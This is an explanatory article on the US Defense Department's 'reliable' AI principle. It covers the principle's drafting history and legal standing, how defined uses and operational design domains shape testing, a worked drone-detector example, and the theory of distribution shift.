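# Well-defined uses and life-cycle testing in the Pentagon's "reliable" AI principle

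## What does the "reliable" principle say, and where did its wording come from?

Since February 2020, the US Defense Department has had five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to both combat and non-combat functions, including weapons and personnel software. The reliable principle, which bears most directly on engineering, ties each AI capability to a stated use and calls for testing within that use throughout the capability's life. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory body, drafted the principle in 2019, and Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version four months later.

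The official wording appears in the Department of Defense's press release of 24 February 2020, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The principle is one sentence long and begins with a promise that the department's AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses". The release doesn't define these terms, but their ordinary engineering sense is plain enough. A use is explicit if someone has written it down, so that the buyer, the tester and the commander all work from the same text. It is well defined if readers can tell from the text whether a given job falls inside it. For example, "helps intelligence analysts" is too vague to be well defined, while "marks vehicles in video from this model of drone camera" comes much closer.

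The principle then requires checks of "safety, security, and effectiveness". A safe system does not cause unintended harm. A secure one resists tampering, theft and deception. An effective one does its job. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a vehicle detector that performs well on a test range is effective there but insecure if an enemy can hide vehicles from it with a painted pattern.

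The principle makes these qualities subject to "testing and assurance". Assurance is the justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, which people build from test results, analysis and documents. Assurance matters because no finite set of tests covers every situation, so somebody always has to argue from the tested cases to the untested ones.

The principle limits testing to the defined uses, so the department promises nothing about a capability outside them, and a good result for one use does not carry over to another. It also requires testing across "entire life-cycles", from design and data collection through fielding and updates to retirement, so a single round of testing before delivery is not enough.

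### How a model learns, and how the military tests things

Most current AI rests on machine learning, and the way engineers build such systems is part of why the principle is hard to apply to them. One example is a program that finds trucks in drone video. Maven, the department's flagship AI project since 2017, does this kind of work, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. To build such a program, engineers collect many images, and people label each one "truck" or "no truck". The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program feeds it an image, compares its answer with the label, calculates the size of the error, and shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this until errors on the examples are rare, without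 anyone writing a rule for what a truck looks like.

The images came from somewhere, and that matters. The training distribution is the population of situations, with their frequencies, that the examples represent. If four fifths of the images show desert at midday, a low error rate in training mostly means a low error rate in desert at midday. When the model later meets snow, engineers call the difference distribution shift. (The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, in the longer supporting document, has a narrower definition: a system that keeps learning picks up unwanted behaviour because its surroundings differ from those of its training. The wider sense, which includes models that have stopped learning, is the common one.)

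The Board distinguishes offline learning, where engineers "freeze" the model after training, from online learning, where the model keeps adjusting to new inputs in the field. The distinction matters a great deal to testers because the frozen model they examine is the same one the troops will receive, while a model that learns online may have changed by the following week.

The military's testing vocabulary predates the AI principle. Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it does what users need. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks it against its purpose. If the specification for the truck finder requires it to find 90 per cent of trucks in daylight video, verification tests whether it does, and validation tests whether analysts using it find the convoys they are looking for. The system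 can pass verification but fail validation if the trucks that matter move at night.

Developmental testing happens during design, by or for the programme building the system, to find faults and check it against its specifications. In operational testing, an independent agency has typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for the mission. In the standard acquisition sequence the Board describes, developmental tests run throughout engineering, early operational tests begin in the same phase, and the most realistic operational tests come once the department has started producing and deploying the system.

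### From the Board's draft to the adopted text

The department asked the Defense Innovation Board for principles in July 2018. The Board, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, spent 15 months on the study and heard from more than 100 experts. It tested the draft in a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft, and the Board refined it to preserve ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness". The result was the Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. The Board added that it is an independent adviser and does not speak for the department, which alone would decide what to adopt.

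The department kept the structure and changed much of the wording.

| Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|
| "DoD AI systems should have" | "AI capabilities will have" |
| "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
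| "within that domain of use" | "within those defined uses" |

The press release gives no reasons for any of these edits, so everything about their effect is inference from the words.

The loss of "domain" probably matters most. The Board used the word to cover conditions as well as tasks. Its supporting document asks for systems that can detect when they "shift outside of their intended domain of use", which could happen to a system that finds trucks if fog came in or someone fitted a new camera, even though its task stayed the same. *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, similarly paraphrased the draft as requiring a system to do its job inside the domain its programmers had prepared it for. A "use" can be just a task. A tester who receives only a task has to choose the weather, the terrain and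 the enemy's countermeasures, and the people running the programme can dispute those choices if they dislike the results.

On a more generous reading, a use that leaves out its conditions is arguably not well defined, so "well-defined" sets the limits that "domain" used to set. The plural "uses" also fits a model with several jobs, each of which needs its own tests. This reading makes better sense of the whole sentence, since testing "within" a use means very little if the use has no limits. But it depends on people reading "well-defined" strictly, which the draft's wording did not require.

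"Robustness" is the ability to hold up when inputs or conditions vary. "Effectiveness" is a familiar term in operational testing, which judges whether a system accomplishes its mission. A system can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other on the same data. For example, a truck finder might be tested on 1,000 scenes, 950 clear and 50 full of smoke, and succeed in every clear scene but fail in every smoky one. Its overall score of 95 per cent would pass a 90 per cent requirement for effectiveness. A tester looking for robustness would score the smoky scenes separately and get zero.

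Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" did add something. A program that never marks anything as a truck is stable under all conditions but useless, and the draft had no word for that failing. Realistic operational tests ought to include smoke and enemy interference anyway, and "security", which stayed in the text, covers at least the part of robustness that meant resistance to deliberate attack. But testers lose the explicit instruction to look for conditions under which performance collapses.

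A subtler change replaced "tested and assured" with "subject to testing and assurance." The draft wording described testing and assurance as complete, while the adopted wording describes a process that applies to a capability whether or not it has been carried out. Read literally, a capability could meet the adopted wording with its tests still pending. The wording may equally be meant to describe a continuing obligation, since life-cycle testing isn't complete until the system retires.

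The two remaining edits changed "should" to "will" and "systems" to "capabilities". "Will" is firmer, because the Board had offered its principles as goals and Esper's department stated them as commitments. The Board had defined an AI system as one with an AI component inside a larger whole, which gives testers a bounded object to test. The release does not define "capability", which could mean the model alone or the model with its sensors, software and operators. Those would need quite different tests.

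### What the Board admitted about testing

In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board was surprisingly frank about how hard the draft principle would be to meet. It began from the department's long history of testing and held that AI "ought not be any different", but then listed ways in which AI is different.

The Board wrote that traditional methods of testing, verification and validation "are insufficient" for some learning systems, such as those whose outputs vary from run to run, that take in a great many variables at once, or that keep learning. This is partly because defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult", which is awkward for a principle that first requires a well-defined domain. The Board recommended research and new standards, and did not exempt these systems.

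Systems that keep learning after deployment are the hardest to verify, because the system in the field is no longer the one that passed testing. Verification would have to happen on board while the system runs, and the Board warned that this could have "substantial policy implications" for systems that need a legal review as weapons. Frozen models are easier because some form of verification is possible, but they also need new techniques, and in practice they do not stay frozen for long. If the department updates an existing model with new data, the result is in effect a new model, and without automatic checks on the data and the choice of model, errors could accumulate from one application to the next.

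A decision aid that forecasts what an adversary will do produces a likelihood, and there may be no "ground truth" to check it against at the time. The Board suggested specific, objective performance measures for such systems but did not say what they would be.

Much of the department's work involves layering AI systems on one another, and the Board wanted testers to consider the whole stack, including what happens when one layer fails. It added that this "may in fact be impossible", because nobody can test, model or simulate so many possible states. For example, if six linked programs can each be in 100 distinguishable conditions, together they have 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. Testing one every second would take more than 31,000 years. Testers can sample the combinations, and most may be harmless, but sampling supports a claim about what usually happens, and failures between systems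 tend to occur in combinations nobody thought to try.

The Board also asked the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government, to assess the state of AI testing in the department. MITRE's findings, which form part of an appendix, were that infrastructure and processes were "not yet equipped" for AI across the department and that tools for validating machine-learning models were lacking. Real-time testing would not cover every unusual case, so simulation would also be needed to establish the limits of safe operation. Suitable data would be hard to get, since the department does not control the places where it fights. Web companies routinely test a new model by giving it to some of their live users and comparing the results, but MITRE judged that doing this with troops would expose them to unnecessary risk.

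The Board said the amount of assurance required should depend on the stakes. The department should require more when lives are at risk, but if no one's life, well-being or property is at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". This sensible distinction is the clearest difference between the supporting document and the adopted principle, which covers all the department's AI capabilities and doesn't vary the assurance required by risk. The same wording applies to a scheduling tool and a missile seeker, so testers have to look elsewhere for how much evidence each needs. The Board did recommend classifying the department's AI uses by risk, creating benchmarks for reliability and strengthening test methods. A manual for operational testers of AI followed in 2024.

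The Board did not expect testing to catch everything, and it meant the reliable principle to work alongside others. Under the governable principle, it wrote that AI systems "will fail to achieve their stated function", perhaps in surprising ways, and asked for means to switch them off.

### What authority the principle has

The principles began as a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, an internal instruction rather than a law. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* reported that officials at the February 2020 briefing said the department would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles. They also said implementing guidance was still to come. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the department's Joint AI Center, spoke of using "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they would comply, and added, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the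 beginning of it."

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum on putting them into practice (Department of Defense, 2021). In January 2023 the department added them to its binding rules on weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Under the directive, any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The reliable principle therefore has the force of a departmental directive for these weapons, but the directive does not extend to the logistics, personnel and office software that the principles also cover.

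The position has been less settled since January 2026, when the Secretary issued a new AI strategy, Department of War (2026), under the name the department has also used since September 2025. The strategy does not mention the 2020 principles, and Defense One (2026) noted that it omits the ethical use of AI altogether. Under the heading of responsible AI, the Secretary called for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage limits that might rule out lawful military applications, and ordered that all existing AI policy guidance be brought into line. A passage on removing "blockers" also lists "test and evaluation and certification". The wording is ambiguous and could mean obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of those policies. A new Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements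 that do not come from statute. The reliable principle is not statutory, so it seems the board could waive it, though the memorandum does not make that connection.

None of this repealed the principles. In October 2026 GAO still described the department's approach to responsible AI as implementing them. Two other moves that year could change their standing in opposite directions. The White House ordered a review and update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). That directive gives the principles their strongest force. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which would write the principles into law for AI-enabled autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The bill refers to them "as in effect on January 1, 2025",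 so a later rewrite by the department would not change what the law required.

The wording has also spread abroad. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in October 2021, call for explicit, well-defined "use cases" and for testing and assurance within them throughout the life cycle. NATO restored "robustness", which the Americans had replaced with "effectiveness". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, closely follows the American version, including "effectiveness" and "well-defined uses". It adds that states should monitor self-learning systems to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. In an article carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, senior defense official Sasha Baker described the Declaration as building on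 the department's own AI principles and policies. The January 2026 strategy mentions working with allies and leading in AI diplomacy, but not the Declaration.

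## What makes a use well defined enough to test?

Two testers could reach opposite verdicts on whether a program can "find vehicles in drone video", even though most people would know roughly what that purpose means. Suppose one runs the program on summer footage of open desert, where it finds 96 per cent of the vehicles, and the other runs it on winter footage of a forest, where it finds 40 per cent. Both have tested the stated purpose, and its wording doesn't specify which result counts. Somebody first has to specify the operating conditions, the users and their procedures, the score that counts as success, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

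### What a purpose leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the reliable principle "essentially a mandate" for each system to have a concept of employment with well-defined uses. A concept of employment describes who will use a system, for what, and by what procedure. The procedure changes what the system has to achieve. For example, a few false marks from a vehicle detector are a nuisance if an analyst checks every mark, but they could kill people if the marks go straight to a weapon.

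Military planners traditionally left many assumptions unstated because people could infer them, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume on systems that act physically without continuous human control. Nobody has to tell an analyst, for example, that a vehicle's shadow is not a second vehicle. Software lacks that common sense, so its designers and testers need the assumptions in writing.

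A definition also needs a measure of success that testers can apply. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a hard-to-test requirement. It could mean the best human or the average one, and it could refer to peak performance, typical performance or the chance of doing badly. A tester could pass or fail the same detector depending on the choice. The department also concedes that there are no well-established metrics for the ethical principles themselves, so each programme has to find its own.

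The definition of a use should also cover the consequences of errors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers of AI to evaluate the consequences of potential system errors. Otherwise testers can easily group together cases that look alike but have very different consequences. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planning system that proposes to reassign two units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and could miss the danger of the second by testing only the first.

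### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars record operating conditions in a standard form called the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In practice, an engineer lists the variables that matter, gives each a permitted range, and adds a rule for what happens outside those ranges. For example, a car might drive itself only on motorways, in dry or wet weather, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. If it starts to snow, the car prompts the driver to take over and pulls over if nobody responds.

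Aviation has an older, related idea, the flight envelope. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes it as, at a minimum, a combination of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) at which an aircraft must operate properly. The combination matters because a speed that is safe at one altitude may be unsafe at another, which a list of separate ranges can't express. Some researchers therefore describe complex domains with ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and the relations between them.

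*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) extends the idea beyond vehicles to any computing system. It defines the domain as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *u* is how useful the system is in context *c*. One example is a network that carries 10 packets of data a second as long as interference stays below a stated level. This definition helps testers because it ties each level of performance to the conditions in which someone has promised it. For systems that learn, however, the domain may be hard to determine precisely in advance, according to the paper.

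*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a civilian project close to the military case, a detector that has to tell intruding drones from birds and other objects. The engineers began with operational scenarios from experts in the field. Each scenario defined the environmental conditions, the moving objects, the fixed scenery, and the attributes of both, such as the type of drone or the position of the sun. The engineers specified the domain for the whole system and then refined it for the machine-learning part. For example, rain may matter to an aircraft because of icing, but it affects the model only by changing the picture.

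Defence testers tend to speak of an "envelope". The manual for operational testers requires them to define the operational space and gather evidence across all of it. They must also assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions "across the operating envelope", including when the system leaves the envelope of expected performance. This matters because a detector that stops working in fog is much less dangerous if the analyst knows it has stopped.

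The domain that designers declare for a system can differ from the conditions in which it performs well, though the vocabulary can obscure this difference. Only tests can reveal where the system performs well. For example, a detector may fail at dusk even though its designers included dusk in the domain, or work well in light rain, which they left out.

The department's AI office makes the declared domain part of its idea of assurance. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". They ask developers to document the mission, how people will employ the system, the expected use and the scope of operations, including foreseeable misuse. An obvious misuse of a vehicle detector would be leaving it on after sunset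 because it had worked all afternoon. Kapusta and colleagues set no pass marks, so a programme could follow their process and still choose a threshold that was far too low.

### Three definitions of one drone detector

One example is a machine-learning program that marks vehicles in video from a surveillance drone. Eight conditions seem likely to affect it, and this illustration gives each one four levels. The department's autonomy guidebook lists several of these conditions, such as light, vegetation and background clutter, as test factors. The table shows which levels a reasonable first definition might permit.

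| Condition | Levels inside the domain | Levels outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | plain; rolling hills | mountains; town streets |
| Ground cover | bare soil; grass or crops | forest; snow |
| Light | full daylight; low sun | moonlit night; dark night |
| Weather | clear; haze or dust | rain; fog |
| Altitude above ground | 500–1,500 m; 1,500–3,000 m | under 500 m; over 3,000 m |
| Camera angle from straight down | 0–20°; 20–45° | 45–60°; over 60° |
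| Camouflage | none; mud or paint | partial netting; full netting |
| Clutter (vehicle-sized objects in view that are not vehicles) | 0–5; 6–20 | 21–50; over 50 |

The definition "find vehicles in drone video to support intelligence analysts" is vague. A tester can run the detector on some footage and report a score, but the score applies only to that footage.

An overly narrow definition would be "detect parked, uncamouflaged six-wheeled trucks on bare, flat ground in clear weather at noon, from 1,000 metres, with the camera pointing straight down". A tester could reach a firm conclusion after a modest number of flights, especially if the definition also had a pass mark. But the conclusion would be almost useless, because convoys move and have good reason not to park in the open at noon.

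A usable definition takes more words:

> The detector marks cars, trucks and armoured vehicles in live colour video from one named model of camera, so that a trained analyst can decide where to look more closely. The analyst confirms each mark by eye before reporting it, and nobody selects a target from the marks alone. The detector works at the permitted levels in the table, when the ground is no more than 4 km from the camera along its line of sight. At every permitted level of every condition, it finds at least 90 per cent of the vehicles that stay in view for three seconds, and makes no more than ten false marks an hour. A missed vehicle may expose troops to attack, while a false mark takes up about 20 seconds of the analyst's time. Outside the permitted conditions, the display removes the marks and warns the analyst, who then searches by eye.

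This definition supports conclusions that the vague one could not. If the detector passes, a tester can conclude that it meets these thresholds for these users in these conditions, with whatever confidence the number of tests allows. If it fails only in low sun, the programme can either improve it or remove low sun from the domain. If a commander asks how the detector performs in snow, the answer is that nobody has any evidence.

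The 4 km limit is there because the camera's distance to the ground along its line of sight depends on both altitude and camera angle. It equals the altitude divided by the cosine of the camera's angle from vertical. The distance is 500 metres when the camera looks straight down from 500 metres, but about 4,240 metres when it looks from 3,000 metres at 45 degrees. At the longer distance, the same truck appears only about an eighth as wide in the picture. An altitude of 3,000 metres and an angle of 45 degrees are each acceptable alone, but together they may leave too few pixels for the model to work with.

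The thresholds need similar care. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its marks that fall on real vehicles. The manual lists both among the metrics for a test strategy, but precision depends on how many vehicles are present. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of vehicles and makes ten false marks an hour. In an hour over busy country with 100 vehicles, it makes 90 correct marks and ten false ones, so its precision is 90 per cent. In an hour over a quiet road with ten vehicles, it makes nine correct marks and ten false ones, so its precision falls to 47 per cent although the detector is no worse. A limit on false marks per hour avoids this problem. It also translates directly into the analyst's time, since ten false marks at 20 seconds each take just over three minutes.

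These thresholds could not be justified if the marks were used to choose targets for a weapon. Even if the software and conditions were the same, a false mark would have a quite different consequence, so the programme would need a new definition of the use and new tests.

### Passing the test by shrinking the domain

Even the usable definition is fairly narrow, since it permits 256 of the 65,536 possible combinations of levels. A programme under pressure to deliver could keep excluding conditions from it until the detector passed. The detector would then have an explicit, well-defined use and an excellent test result, but analysts could hardly ever use it.

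The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "too broad or too narrow". Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers without expertise in autonomy may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. They may list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may give up and delete the detailed behaviour as untestable, which leaves only a general aim, too broad for the designer to tell what the arm needs to do.

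The guidebook's answer is task-based certification, in which testers certify a system for a few tasks in limited operations, then add more as evidence accumulates, much as human operators earn qualifications one at a time. The drone detector might start with the domain in the table. While analysts used it by day, the programme could collect footage on moonlit nights, retrain the model and test it in those conditions, and add moonlight to the domain only if the model met the thresholds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes a technique that would help testers choose what to add. They test at the edges of the domain and beyond, and measure how performance declines as conditions get harder. If a detector still finds 88 per cent of vehicles in light rain but only 15 per cent in fog, it is nearly ready for use in light rain but needs much more work before it can be used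 in fog.

This is a good answer if the domain does grow. According to the guidebook, task-based certification assumes continuing improvement and needs money for realistic scenarios and test environments. A programme that has already passed may spend its money on other things. One safeguard would be to compare the domain with the mission. Kapusta and colleagues have developers describe the mission need before they define any claims about the system, which gives reviewers a description to compare the domain with. If a unit flies 40 per cent of its sorties at night, a daylight detector can't help with those sorties however well it scores, and the people deciding whether to field it should see that figure beside the test result.

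### The department's tools for writing definitions

The department's oldest tool for this work is the Defense Innovation Unit's "Responsible AI Guidelines", released in November 2021 after 18 months of work with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and others. The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the military, and it meant the guidelines specifically for its own programmes. According to Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, they give companies and programme managers a step-by-step framework, partly to clarify end goals, align expectations and acknowledge trade-offs at the outset. A company might think "vehicles" means vehicles in plain view, while the military unit expects it to include those under netting. That misunderstanding is much easier to fix before anyone has collected the training images.

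The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) drew on those guidelines and their worksheets for its Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023) describes the toolkit as an online platform with guidance for modular assessments of AI projects. The CDAO added a version for generative AI in December 2024. The toolkit reaches further than the guidelines because the manual for operational testers, which requires a test strategy to document how a system aligns with the five ethical principles, refers testers to the toolkit for the specifics.

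The 2025 guidebooks contain the most direct advice on wording. In the autonomy volume, the Department of Defense recommends that requirements focus on what a system should do, not how, unless the method is itself a requirement. It also advises writers to identify which decisions the system will make, use measurable goals where possible, record the operating constraints they have assumed, and check the requirements for conflicts. The usable definition of the drone detector follows most of this advice. For example, it leaves the choice of model open and lets the analyst decide whether to report a vehicle.

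It is less clear which of these tools remain in force. Only the manual, effective from December 2024, was written as binding procedures. The guidelines applied to one organisation's programmes, and the department describes the autonomy guidebook as "not a directive". All of them predate the January 2026 strategy, in which the Department of War refocused the CDAO on the foundations for seven priority projects. The department also ordered the CDAO to align existing guidance, according to the passage of the strategy quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. An order to align guidance does not withdraw it, so the tools most likely remain in place but are open to revision. The public record does not show whether the CDAO has since changed or dropped the toolkit, or whether the Defense Innovation Unit still requires its guidelines.

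### War does not keep to a specification

A more basic objection is that no definition will survive a war. A 2022 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cited the military saying that "no plan survives first contact" and added that an enemy would look specifically for weaknesses in AI systems. The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest here. Richard and colleagues note that engineers can state a car's domain fairly well in advance, in terms of weather, road types and speeds, while the contested setting of military command "resists comparable specification". Unlike the weather, enemy soldiers deliberately try to defeat a system, for example by putting netting over trucks to hide them from a detector.

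Missions change as well. According to the autonomy guidebook, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built to destroy fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The guidebook also includes a hypothetical surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, designed for a minor conflict and then needed in a major one where the enemy blocks GPS. A tester who had insisted on the bomb's original use would have been right that the evidence covered only that use, but would not have helped the people who needed the bomb for moving targets.

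Even a definition that fails to predict how a system will be used in war is useful, because a commander can use it to recognize when a use goes beyond the test evidence. That is worth knowing even if the commander decides to go ahead. The GBU-12 crews could invent new techniques and judge for themselves whether they worked. Autonomous systems will not always have human operators to do this, and under the guidebook, testers are expected to do much of the work of proving a new use.

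A programme can also allow for change, and give units some freedom, by dividing the domain into tiers. In the inner tier, with the conditions in the table, the analyst uses the drone detector normally. A middle tier might include rain and moonlit nights, where the detector had found only 70 per cent of vehicles in tests. The analyst could still use its marks but would also have to search the whole picture by eye. In the outer tier, the marks would be off unless a commander ordered otherwise, knowing that no evidence supported the decision.

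Software can enforce some of these limits. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a design in which an overseer program switches from a high-performing machine-learning component to a weaker one known to be safe. This moves some of the difficulty to the overseer, the safe component and the connections between them, all of which testers then have to examine.

It also works only for conditions that the system can measure. An altimeter shows when the drone has climbed too high, and a light sensor shows when the sun has set. But if a truck under camouflage netting looks like a bush to the detector, the picture may contain no sign that the detector is outside its domain. Camouflage is therefore the hardest limit to monitor, and it is also the condition that the enemy controls most directly. The programme would have to rely on other sources, such as radar or reports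 from patrols, to learn that the enemy had started using nets. The objection is largely right on this point. A written limit on camouflage still helps testers, but it gives an analyst little protection when the enemy starts using nets.

Richard and colleagues suggest that testers sample systematically from a declared operational space and claim coverage of that space alone. When the declared space no longer matches the real one, testers need to update the evidence. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The autonomy guidebook warns both that a system may fail in a mission it was never fit for and that heavy, outdated test procedures may delay a system that would have worked. How much retesting a new mission needs depends on how well a trained model's performance carries over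 to conditions it has not encountered before.

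## Why is machine learning hard to trust outside its training data?

Engineers train a model by lowering its average error over a set of examples. In symbols, the training program looks for the model *f* with the smallest value of

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is one of *n* training images, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sum contains only the training images, so a condition that is rare among them hardly affects it. If no image shows snow, two models that differ only in how they handle snow get identical scores, and it is more or less an accident which one the engineers end up with.

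A model can also reach a low error by using cues that hold only in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to separate trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck, because it has learned what distinguishes trucks from cars, not what makes something a truck. The drone detector could go wrong in a similar way. Vehicles in the desert at midday cast hard, dark shadows, so a model that mostly looks for shadows would do well on desert footage. Those shadows disappear under a snow cloud. Testers could not tell from the desert score alone whether the model had learned to recognize trucks or only their shadows.

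Covariate shift occurs when familiar objects look different than they did in the training data, such as trucks in snow. Semantic shift occurs when new kinds of object appear, such as a vehicle that no training label covers. Either can happen suddenly, when a unit deploys somewhere new, or slowly after the system is fielded.

### The snow calculation

Suppose the drone detector is right on 95 per cent of images in clear conditions and 40 per cent in snow. If 10 per cent of the test images show snow, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40, or 89.5 per cent. If the department then sends it on a winter deployment where 70 per cent of the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40, or 56.5 per cent. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of snow images, since the model's accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged.

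A tester who knows how common snow will be can predict the detector's accuracy in the deployment without flying again, by reweighting the test results. Out of 1,000 test images, the detector got 855 of the 900 clear ones right and 40 of the 100 snowy ones. Clear images will make up 30 per cent of the deployment, compared with 90 per cent of the test, so each gets a weight of one third. Snowy images will make up 70 per cent, compared with 10 per cent, so each gets a weight of seven. The weighted number of correct answers is 285 + 280, or 565 out of 1,000, which is 56.5 per cent.

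Reweighting works only if the tester has the right weights. If planners expect 30 per cent snow, it gives an accuracy of 78.5 per cent, which is 22 points too high for the actual winter. It also relies heavily on a few images. With only 100 snowy images, the detector's accuracy in snow could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, so the forecast for the deployment should be a range from about 50 to 63 per cent. If the test had no snowy images, the weight would be 70 divided by zero, and no calculation from the test results could show how accurate the detector is in snow.

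A more dangerous failure occurs when the test includes snow, but the wrong kind. Suppose the test images showed a light dusting, but the detector is deployed in deep drifts, where it is right only 20 per cent of the time. Its real accuracy is then 42.5 per cent, but the reweighted estimate is still 56.5 per cent, and nothing in the test data reveals the error. The same happens with any condition that nobody recorded, because a tester can't reweight for it.

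Even a perfect forecast of the images may not be enough. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), one standard guarantee for reweighting assumes that a given input has the same chance of each label in both settings. Inflatable decoys break this assumption, because a shape that was always a tank in the test footage might be a balloon half the time at the front.

### What theory can guarantee

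Ordinary test statistics rely on a result called Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average of the population it came from. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that this does not hold when the sample comes from one setting and the question concerns another, so the usual guarantee fails too. The best-known replacement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target, and prove that for any model *h*,

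ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here ε_S(*h*), the source error, is the probability that the model is wrong on an image from the training conditions, and ε_T(*h*) is the same probability for an image from the new conditions. The other two terms depend on the whole set of models that the training method could have produced.

The divergence *d* measures how differently those models can behave in the two settings. Any two models in the set disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. λ, the error of the best joint model, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the set achieves.

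On a target image, *h* can be wrong only if the best joint model is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target images is at most ½*d* higher than on source images. On source images, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5 per cent, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 4 points, the target error can't exceed 19 per cent.

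A tester can estimate the source error from the ordinary test set. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled images from the new conditions, because a tester can see whether two models disagree without knowing the right answer. Working from a limited sample of images adds a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows. Ben-David and colleagues also show that a tester can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source images from target images, since the classifier does better when the two settings are further apart.

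λ is the term that nobody can compute from unlabelled footage, because it includes errors on target images, and counting errors requires the right answers. Two winter fronts could produce identical video, with real tanks on one and inflatable ones on the other. Every statistic of the unlabelled images would match, yet λ could be small on the first front and large on the second. And a programme that had enough labelled winter footage to estimate λ would hardly need the bound, since it could simply measure the detector's error in winter.

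Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some model does well in both settings. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one group of email users to another, since people broadly agree about what counts as spam, but it is riskier in war. A popular remedy is to process the data until the two settings look alike, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this may not be enough if no model has a low error in both.

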